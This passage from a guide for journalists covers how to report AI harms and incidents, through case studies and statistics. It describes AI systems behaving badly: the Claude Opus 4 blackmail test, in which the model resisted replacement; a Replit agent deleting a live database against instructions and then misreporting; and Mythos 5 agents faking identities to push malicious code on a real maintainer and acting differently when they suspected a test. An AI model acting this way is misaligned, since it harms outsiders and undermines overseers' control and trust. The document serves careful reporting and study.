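| Harms estimated from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times as many |
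| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times as many |
| Individual cases left after removing composites and duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of conversations that went badly | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

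By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose, but the average conversation became safer. A newspaper could truthfully report either trend alone, and readers would get a very different impression depending on which one it reported.

The estimates are rough. OpenAI measured the failures on conversations it had chosen because they were challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers assumed that the failure rate stayed the same until August 2025, so the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own newer models. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, but companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, could have a worse record. Finally, many users who got an undesirable reply may have come to no harm.

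Mengesha and colleagues allowed for some of this uncertainty by running the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. In about 59% of the runs, exposure rose while the rate of harm fell. In about 10% both rose, and in the remaining 32% the changes were too small to classify. "Chatbots are probably getting safer per conversation" is a fair reading of those results, but "chatbots are getting safer" leaves out both the doubt and the growing number of bad conversations.

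### What to print beside the number

A reporter can avoid most of the mistakes in these cases by telling readers who or what was counted, out of how many, and compared with what. She should also say what kind of evidence she is citing. An individual case shows what happened to one person, a correlation shows that two things occur together, and an experiment can show that one caused the other.

| Claim | What the number counts | Compared with what | Kind of evidence |
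|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram makes body image worse for "one in three teen girls" | Fewer than 50 of under 150 girls who already had body image problems | The girls' own guesses about life without Instagram | Users' opinions |
| Unhappy teenagers see more posts about bodies and eating | Posts shown to 223 of 1,149 teenagers | Posts shown to the other 926 | Correlation |
| Leaving Facebook makes people slightly happier | American adults paid to leave for four weeks | Similar adults who stayed | Experiment |
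| Meta and Google harmed a young user | One woman | The jury's view of what would have happened otherwise | Case |
| Chatbots caused up to 110,025 harms in 2025 | People, chatbot characters and test results added together | Two suicides in 2024 | Cases mixed with company disclosures |

This information often fits into one sentence. For example, the newspaper could have written of the Instagram slide that "in a small company survey, about a third of teenage girls who already had body image problems said Instagram made them worse, and about a fifth said it made them better." This wording is less striking than "one in three teen girls", but the newspaper would not have had to defend it.

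Suppose a school counsellor tells a local newspaper that six pupils who harmed themselves this year had been confiding in the same companion chatbot. The reporter should first ask how many pupils harmed themselves in total. If the answer is ten, 60% of them used the chatbot. She would expect that even if the chatbot had no effect, provided 60% of all the pupils at the school use it. If only 10% use it, she would expect one of the ten to have used it, and the counsellor may have noticed something real.

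Ten pupils are still too few to settle the question, and lonely pupils may be more likely both to use the chatbot and to harm themselves. The reporter could ask other schools for the same two figures. She could also ask the company how many users under 18 it has, how many of them mention self-harm to its chatbot, and how often the chatbot responds badly. If the company refuses, she should report the refusal and say that nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

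A reporter can cover a single case without knowing how common such cases are. If a family shows her months of messages in which a chatbot encouraged their child to self-harm, and she can confirm that the messages are genuine, she can publish what the chatbot wrote. She should not tell readers that chatbots are driving a rise in self-harm, because one family's messages aren't enough evidence for that claim.

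## Deciding whether an AI story reports a real incident

A family's saved messages at least record something that happened to a real child. Many AI stories reach a newsroom with weaker evidence, such as a conference anecdote, a company's account of its own experiment, or a stranger's screenshot. Any of these can end up under a headline about an AI that "went rogue", so a reporter needs to work out whether anything happened and, if so, what kind of event it was.

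Six questions will usually get her there.

| Question | What the answer settles |
|---|---|
| Did it happen? | If not, the story is a false alarm |
| Was it a test? | Nothing yet, because a test can affect outsiders |
| Who set the conditions? | How far the behaviour depended on an unusual set-up |
| Did it reach real people or systems? | If so, and it did harm or went beyond what anyone had permitted, it was an incident. If not, it was a test finding, or a hazard if it could plausibly have led to an incident outside the experiment |
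| What harm followed? | How serious the incident was |
| What record exists, and who besides the developer has seen it? | Whether she can state the label as fact. If nobody can check the central claim, it is unresolved |

The easiest question to answer is whether the AI system was being tested, but that answer is also the easiest to misuse. Testers sometimes run an AI system on the open internet, where it can do real damage, so an editor who hears "it was a test" still doesn't know whether the system affected anyone outside the test.

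Each label applies to one claim, and an article may contain several claims. A story can correctly report that an AI agent sent a threatening email but be wrong that it did so to save itself. A newspaper can also label a claim "unresolved", provided it tells readers what information is missing.

### The Air Force drone

In May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat in London and posted a summary on its website. According to the summary, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval to strike. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

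*Vice* ran the story under a headline in which the drone "goes rogue" and "kills human operator" before mentioning the simulation. Within a day or so the society added a correction. Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment: "We've never run that experiment." An Air Force spokeswoman told *Insider* that no such simulation had taken place.

The story fails the first question, so it is a false alarm. An official denial is weak evidence by itself, but nobody had produced a date, a place, a programme or a second witness, and the coverage rested on a few sentences on the conference host's website. A reporter could have asked Hamilton when the simulation ran and who wrote the software. Even if he had answered both questions, the story would have described a test finding, because the operator's death would have been simulated.

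Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible, so a newspaper could have accurately reported that the officer in charge of testing AI for the Air Force was worried about it.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about teaching chatbots to bargain. Two bots had to divide books, hats and balls that were worth different points to each. The bots learned first from thousands of negotiations between people and then by playing against each other. Their points depended only on the deal, so nothing rewarded proper English. When both bots kept learning, they drifted into repetitive strings of words that no person would use. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they kept one bot fixed while the other learned.

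By the end of July, *The Independent* and other outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut down its robots because they had started talking in their own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is ordinary work. Facebook had contributed to the confusion by announcing in June that the agents had developed their own language for negotiating. That description is fair if "language" means a degraded code, but it could also be read as the more alarming claim that the agents had found a way to keep secrets.

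The bots' drift into garbled English was therefore a minor test finding, and the story of a panicked shutdown was a false alarm. The paper had been public for weeks, so a reporter could have checked the story in an afternoon. She might also have found that the bots had learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them, so that they could later give them up as a "concession". Nobody had programmed them to do this. They learned to mislead because it worked, and that was a more important result than the garbled English that made the headlines.

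### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Anthropic published a safety report with its AI model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one experiment, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails implied that the new system shared its values.

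TechCrunch's headline described Anthropic's new model as turning to blackmail when engineers "try to take it offline". The present tense suggests a habit, and the plural suggests several engineers. The BBC's wording, "if told it will be removed", was closer to what happened. Anthropic had invented an engineer and his affair for a test scenario in which the model could only blackmail him or accept its replacement. Anthropic reported that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

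The event happened, but in a test under conditions the developer chose, and it affected no real person, so it is a test finding. The 84% is a share of runs of one scenario and doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails anyone. To estimate that rate, a newspaper would need to know how often a deployed model faces replacement while it has access to a secret in its email, and nobody has measured that.

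Better evidence became available a month later, when Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers and released the code so that others could repeat them. In the tests, most of the models sometimes resorted to blackmail, but Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

Some evidence suggests that the model was not only playing along. In a version of the experiment that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This evidence is uncertain because a model's statements may not reflect what it has worked out. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog sensibly suggests checking, for any result of this kind, whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves in the test as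 it would outside one. A reporter can ask the researchers about both.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, posted updates as he built an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. On about the ninth day, he reported that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission.

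Lemkin lost the data behind an experimental application, then restored it even though the agent had told him that was impossible. *Fortune* reported that the tool had wiped out "a software company's database", and Tom's Hardware reported that the platform had gone rogue and deleted an "entire company database". From these descriptions, a reader might picture a firm losing its customer accounts.

This was still an incident because, although Lemkin was experimenting, the database was live and the agent acted on it against his instructions. The evidence is also good. Lemkin posted screenshots at the time, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones. His admission, like Citigroup's in 2022, is stronger evidence than a denial would have been.

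The coverage was weakest on the agent's motive. An agent's own account of a failure is unreliable, yet many articles repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked" or said that it had lied about the restoration. Its false statement about restoring the data may have been another error rather than a lie.

### The posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where AI agents would post and people would only watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness and proposing to talk where humans couldn't read them. *Forbes* ran a headline crediting the agents with creating their own religion.

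The posts existed, but it is hard to tell whether AI agents wrote them on their own initiative, which was the interesting claim. Wiz, a security company that examined the site, found that it had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a person with a simple script. Wiz also found that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people. An owner could tell an agent what to post. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, traced some of the most widely shared screenshots to people marketing their own products, and could not find one of the posts shown on the site.

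The right label for any one post was "unresolved" until a reporter had spoken to the account's owner and seen the agent's instructions and logs. Those records exist in principle, so a reporter might have settled a few cases by spending an afternoon messaging owners. A post about escaping human control would not have been an incident unless an agent then did something to a real person or system. Talk about conspiracy is also common in the fiction and forum posts that language models learn from.

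Wiz had meanwhile found a security flaw that was less eye-catching than screenshots of a new religion but could be assessed without any theory about machine minds. A badly configured database exposed private messages, about 35,000 email addresses and credentials that would let outsiders take over any agent on the site. Wiz reported the fault and the site fixed it within hours. Unless someone else had already got in, this was a hazard rather than an incident. It was serious because many of the agents could read their owners' email and files.

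### A test that was also an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026 it was giving models a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, states that staff found some agents had gone outside the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations.

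In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI's totals fit with the figure for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which counts nine runs with unsanctioned actions:

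| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Unsanctioned acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These numbers are easy to misread. Most of the 19 acts belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but reporters can't infer from this how often it would misbehave for a customer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that in ten Mythos 5 runs the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route, and that the model tried it anyway in seven of them. A hurried reporter could easily confuse these ten runs with the ten different runs in which agents acted against outsiders.

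AISI set unusual conditions for the agents. It deliberately gave them internet access. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outsiders alone. The faulty instructions also made some runs harder. AISI acknowledges that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain it, because in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

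This was still an incident, because the maintainer was a real person who had not agreed to take part in a test.

In August, AISI said that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm" and that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. The technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026) on his programming blog, adds "to the best of our knowledge". By October, AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". Further investigation may have justified the stronger claim, but a newspaper in August had grounds only for the weaker one. AISI also warned that in several cases the margin for avoiding harm had been narrow and had depended on people being alert.

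The record is unusually strong for an AI story. The organisation that found the behaviour did not build the model. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its rules and helped remove what the agent had left behind. AISI shared the full transcripts with a few Anthropic researchers and arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to conduct a review. AISI had an interest of its own because it ran the test, but it admits in its report that it lacked monitoring designed for the job and was too slow to reconsider open internet access. Those admissions suggest that the report was not written to make AISI look good.

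### What the October analyses added

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) contains many striking numbers, nearly all of them from tests. No model in the study reached the real internet, because a simulator with no internet connection made up the responses to everything the models tried to do.

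The researchers began with the July run. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary, so the researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

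They also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates for the other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. Astra's figure calls for caution because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

AISI and Anthropic agree that the July behaviour was severe and that Anthropic's newer models attack much less, but they differ on why the attacks declined. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit training, because the newer models are also much more likely to recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might not behave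 well outside one.

AISI's caution looks right on this evidence, though both explanations could be partly true. Deciding between them would require a test that the newer models don't recognise as a test. Until then, we know that newer models attacked less in simulations, but we don't know whether they are safer.

### How the press reported it

Several outlets summarized the August report briefly and almost accurately. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentioned the internet access, the disabled filters and AISI's doubt about what the agent had understood. Scientific American gave the figures for runs and acts, and reported that the maintainer refused and that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. ITPro, a technology publication, included the essential verb "tried" in its headline, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI tried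 to dupe devs in social engineering attack*.

Other stories changed an important detail. The change in Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) mattered most, because other publishers reprint the agency's reports. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, used the wrong verb. V2 Radio's *UK experts sound alarm after AI caught trying to trick human* (2026) misidentified the target, and the technology site Engadget used a colourful noun in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*.

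| Outlet | Its wording | What AISI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "breaches"; fake identities used to gain access to "secure systems" | The most serious attempts failed; the identities were meant to get code approved in a public project |
| The Record | The agent "planted malicious code in a real software project" | The agent proposed the code and the maintainer refused it |
| V2 Radio | The agent sought access to a popular development platform in order to sabotage it | The agent targeted one project hosted on the platform |
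| Engadget | "hacking spree" | 19 acts in 10 of 122 runs, mostly one connected effort |

The word "planted" has some basis, since anyone can see a proposed change on a project's public page, but most readers will assume that the code was added to the project. "Breach" also normally means that somebody got in. Engadget's article included caveats that its headline lacked, such as AISI's statement that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The same Reuters report also appeared in Pakistan as Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026), so readers saw the same opening sentence under headlines that differed on whether anything had been broken into.

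Headlines also differed in whom they held responsible. Reuters named the two companies' agents and left out AISI, while Willison wrote that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies". An article should report both that AISI gave the agents internet access without suitable monitoring and that Anthropic trained the model that deceived people.

Beats seem to have affected what outlets treated as the news more than whether they got the facts right. CyberScoop, which covers security, stressed that the model had not escaped its secure test environment, a distinction that matters to people who build such environments. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* included a detail from the technical report, that the model had sometimes held back from going further. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), written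 for readers who follow regulation, led with the changes to AISI's procedures. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* kept the institute's plea for "caution and nuance". A handful of outlets covering one event is too little evidence to rank the beats. The Record is as specialised as CyberScoop, but its description of the attack omitted the maintainer's refusal.

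eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* says AISI stressed that none of the attempts caused harm, but in August AISI had said only that it had found no evidence of harm. The mistake made the event sound safer, and writers are less likely to notice this kind of mistake because it feels responsible.

### "Only a test"

Semafor called the behaviour alarming but wrote that the agents were being tested on cyberattacks, "so were doing what was asked of them". That explanation is too generous. AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, not to deceive a volunteer programmer, and it says the deception emerged while the agent pursued its task.

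An editor who relied only on Semafor's reasoning would have missed a worse case, also from a test of a Claude model, that had become public days earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a malicious software package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, where it obtained credentials. The test setup was part of the cause, because the model's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

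A model that believes nothing is real can still harm people. In July, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often justified this with bad reasoning, and that its errors always favoured carrying on. They note that some models also say during ordinary use that they are in a simulation, and therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said the situation is simulated.

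The developer's first count of such cases is also provisional. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and announced three incidents in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then screened roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A reporter writing in July should have written "Anthropic has found three" rather than "there were three", because the fourth had already happened.

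### When a simulation becomes an event

Coverage of the October studies made the opposite mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, opened by reporting that the model kept attacking a project run by real people "even after it was told its targets were real". Researchers had added that information to the summaries in October's simulated replays. In July the model was attacking a real project, but AISI had not told it that the targets were real. Constantin's sentence combines the real victim from July with the warning from the replays, and so describes an event worse than either. Constantin evidently knew about the replays, because the article's subheading mentions them.

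Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) also combined the two studies in its headline, adding that the attack went on "even when tests flagged the risk to real people". Neither study measured mercy, which is a character trait. The security press also published an inaccurate headline, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). AISI had found no harm, so "Ignored risk of real-world harm" would have been fair.

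A reporter can catch this kind of error by noting beside each sentence in her draft where and when the events happened. "Tried to deceive a maintainer" describes something that happened on the internet in July, while "carried on after 16 corrections" and "60% of runs" describe simulations in the autumn. If a sentence combines the two, she should split it. She could write, "In July an AI model tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code during a British government test. In later simulations, researchers told the model that the programmer was real, and it usually attacked anyway."

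Lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting either the test or the people it reached from a headline. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, from the Australian trade site iTnews, includes both in ten words.

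## Resisting pressure from companies, funders and politics

Most of the mistakes in coverage of the British test seem to result from haste. Other mistakes in technology news benefit someone, often someone who controls something the newsroom needs, such as an interview with a chief executive, a grant that pays a reporter's salary, or the approval of readers who share a political outlook.

### Theranos

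Elizabeth Holmes founded the Californian blood-testing company Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. She said its devices could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. After saying little in public for ten years, she began giving interviews in September 2013, as Theranos prepared to open testing centres in Walgreens pharmacies. The opinion section of *The Wall Street Journal* published an admiring interview that month. *Fortune* put her on its cover in June 2014, and *The New Yorker* profiled her that December. By then investors valued the company at about $9 billion.

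A profile depends on access, and Holmes decided which reporters met her and what they saw of the technology. The two magazine writers also came from other beats. Roger Parloff covered legal affairs for *Fortune*, and Ken Auletta of *The New Yorker* was best known for writing about the media. Both noticed they weren't getting proper answers. Auletta printed Holmes's explanation of how the device worked, called it "comically vague", and mentioned that Theranos had published little data in peer-reviewed journals. Parloff admitted in December 2015 that he had failed to probe "exasperatingly opaque answers".

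Auletta's mostly flattering profile therefore contained the grounds for doubt. Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri who blogged about his profession, read it and did not believe that fingertip samples could give reliable results for so many tests. In early 2015 he took his doubts to John Carreyrou, an investigative reporter at the *Journal* who had consulted him for an earlier article on laboratory billing.

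Carreyrou, whose article appeared in October 2015, treated Theranos as a medical laboratory, while the profile writers had treated it as a start-up with a remarkable founder. He looked for people who had worked in the laboratory and doctors who had used it. He also had his own blood tested by Theranos and by an established competitor, and several results differed. One comparison proves little, because two good laboratories can disagree, but it gave him something specific to ask about. A former senior employee told him that in December 2014 Theranos had used its own device for only 15 of the more than 200 kinds of test it sold. It ran most of the others on ordinary machines from other companies.

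Holmes declined to be interviewed for months, and the company's lawyers threatened to sue the newspaper and pressured former employees. Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the *Journal*, had invested $125 million in Theranos. Carreyrou writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Holmes asked Murdoch to stop the story and that Murdoch left the decision to his editors. Other owners might have intervened, and Carreyrou is describing his own employer. But later events support his reporting on Theranos. In 2016 the company voided two years of results from its device, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

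Carreyrou had two advantages over the profile writers. He knew a laboratory specialist before he became interested in Theranos, and he needed nothing from Holmes. A profile writer can get part of the first advantage by reading the technical passages to someone who runs a similar laboratory and has no connection with the company. She can also ask for a test on her own terms, which for an AI product means choosing the inputs herself instead of watching a rehearsed demonstration.

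### Press releases

Most reporters get much less access to a company or university than Parloff and Auletta did, and start from a press release. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues examined how often exaggeration was already in the release. They collected 462 releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its claims went further than the paper's.

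| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause than the paper made from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

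These rates imply that roughly seven in ten of the stories that exaggerated claims about cause followed an exaggerated press release, and that journalists introduced the exaggeration in the rest.

The figures do not prove that the releases misled the journalists. If a paper reports that people under stress drink more wine, a press officer might write that wine causes stress, and a reporter who never saw the release might make the same mistake after reading the paper. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they point to other evidence that reporters rely heavily on releases.

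Some of the same researchers then ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). They took 312 press releases from nine British press offices before publication and randomly chose which ones would get suggested edits. One kind of edit aligned causal claims with the evidence. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories from the releases chosen for this edit, compared with 52% of stories from the others. For the stories' main claims, the difference was only two percentage points and could easily have been chance.

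This was a weak test because few releases changed. Of the 144 chosen for the edit, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no claim about cause. The press offices accepted the suggestion for 35 of the remaining 59. When Adams and colleagues instead grouped the releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories from careful releases and 32% of stories from careless ones, but this is again a correlation. Careful releases got about as much coverage as the others, which is the experiment's more useful result for press officers. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) later found that such overstatements had become less common in releases.

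A reporter who gets a university's press release can compare it with the paper. An AI company's announcement may have no paper behind it, or only a technical report by the same company. If there is a report, she should look in it for a passage that supports each claim she plans to repeat. She should attribute any claim without such a passage to the company.

### Who gets quoted about AI

Companies also influence coverage by supplying the people reporters quote. In 2018, nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned industry products and announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly senior executives, and one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Articles that relied on industry sources were nearly twice as common as those that relied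 on academics and six times as common as those that relied on government.

Reporters who quote academics may still be relying on people with ties to the industry. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 study of leading AI scholars, found that the 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the citations in research. Per person, they got almost ten times as many news mentions as the other scholars. Journalists may have preferred them because they had press offices or worked on products that readers used.

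More recent counts differ on how far industry sources dominate. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of AI coverage in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The newspaper tended to present these people simply as experts, and critics from universities and civil society as sceptics or "outside" experts.

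In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues found a more even balance in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024. Of 1,247 sources quoted about language models, 30% came from business and 30% from science. The two studies measured different things, since Barakat covered AI in general in one American newspaper. Also, some of the German businesspeople were customers of AI companies, describing how they used chatbots.

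The German balance looks less even when the sources are sorted by expertise. Lüders and colleagues classed 730 sources as experts. Of these, 41% had the skills to build AI systems, and most of that group worked for AI or software companies. Another 25% offered ethical judgements, and only 20% studied how the technology works. A newspaper could therefore quote one executive and one professor in every article and still have nobody independent to check the executive's technical claims. The researchers call their expert categories tentative because two people coding the same sources did not always agree.

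Both counts end in spring 2024, before the agent failures of 2025 and 2026. They also measure only who was quoted, and a company quoted denying a failure has not necessarily influenced the story. Editors can still apply the German categories to a draft by asking which sources built the system, which can test it, and which are affected by it. Editors also need to check that sources are independent, because scientists can have undeclared interests, as the argument over Wuhan showed.

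### Licences and lawsuits

Publishers increasingly have a financial stake in the AI companies their reporters cover. OpenAI has invested heavily in deals to use local publishers' material, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). *The New York Times* and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Axios discloses that OpenAI can use part of its archive and helps fund its expansion into new cities, and says it has editorial independence.

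OpenAI also supports an AI fellowship programme run by the Lenfest Institute, an American organisation that supports local news. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that half of the new money was cash and half was product credits. Credits can encourage a newsroom to build its daily work around one company's tools. Publishers have also seen such funding stop before. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero*, a study of publishers and AI companies, describes earlier support from technology companies as inadequate, sporadic and tied to conditions.

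A newspaper has a reason to go easy on an AI company if it hopes to renew a contract with it, and a reason to publicise the company's faults if it is suing. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, has argued in a speech that publishers should fight AI platforms (*AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*). His reporters may be unaffected, but readers of their articles about OpenAI should know that the *Times* is suing the company.

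Research on car advertising suggests that this kind of pressure can affect coverage of product failures. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, by Graham Beattie and colleagues, found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by car makers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. This is a correlation, but editors face the same kind of decision when a business partner's AI system fails.

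Researchers could use a similar method for AI. They would compare how the same failures were covered by newspapers that license their articles to an AI company, newspapers that are suing it and newspapers that do neither, before and after each deal or lawsuit. Without that comparison, a contract justifies disclosure but is not evidence that any particular story is slanted. The disclosure should appear in every article about the company, including favourable ones. Staff who negotiate the contract should not see stories before publication.

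### Who pays for AI reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays journalists at other organisations to cover AI. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a year with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom, and a salary of $75,000 to $120,000 for most fellows. Hosts have included CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to the center from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided 89%. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided 8%, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks, provided about 1%.

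The smallest of these three shares caused the dispute. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI privately complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting itself, and that NBC added a disclosure. NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start, but the missing disclosure did not make the story wrong.

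The larger donors have links to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Tani notes that Coefficient Giving has ties to the company, and Tallinn led a large investment in it in 2021. An article that embarrasses OpenAI could therefore help a rival company as well as a cause. Nothing in Tani's account suggests that either donor asked for such an article.

Supporters of faster AI development object that newsrooms are accepting free labour from one side of an argument. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replies that the center never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was attacking its funding instead of addressing the facts. People at several host newsrooms told Tani that fellows answer to the host's editors. Tarbell says it chooses applicants for their journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's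 *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

This reply does not fully answer the education writer Stephen Downes's objection that Tarbell has already exercised influence by choosing the fellows. The newsrooms interview candidates too, but only after Tarbell has screened them. The money can also change how much newsrooms cover AI. If a newspaper with one technology reporter gains a second who covers only AI, it will probably publish more stories about AI failures, even if nobody tells the new reporter what to write. It might then miss fewer failures, raise more false alarms, or both.

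Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting such fellows, but he credits them with real scoops, including some that were positive about AI and some that were critical of Anthropic. His employer, Semafor, briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of their work. A few examples cannot show whether the fellowship changes coverage overall. To find out, researchers would have to compare fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat and check how many of each proved accurate. Neither OpenAI's complaint nor Tarbell's reply, as Tani reports them, includes such a comparison.

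Tarbell has since begun to fund whole projects. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it had pledged $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants include $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A newsroom can replace one fellow fairly easily, but a programme that depends on a single donor may have to close if the donor withdraws.

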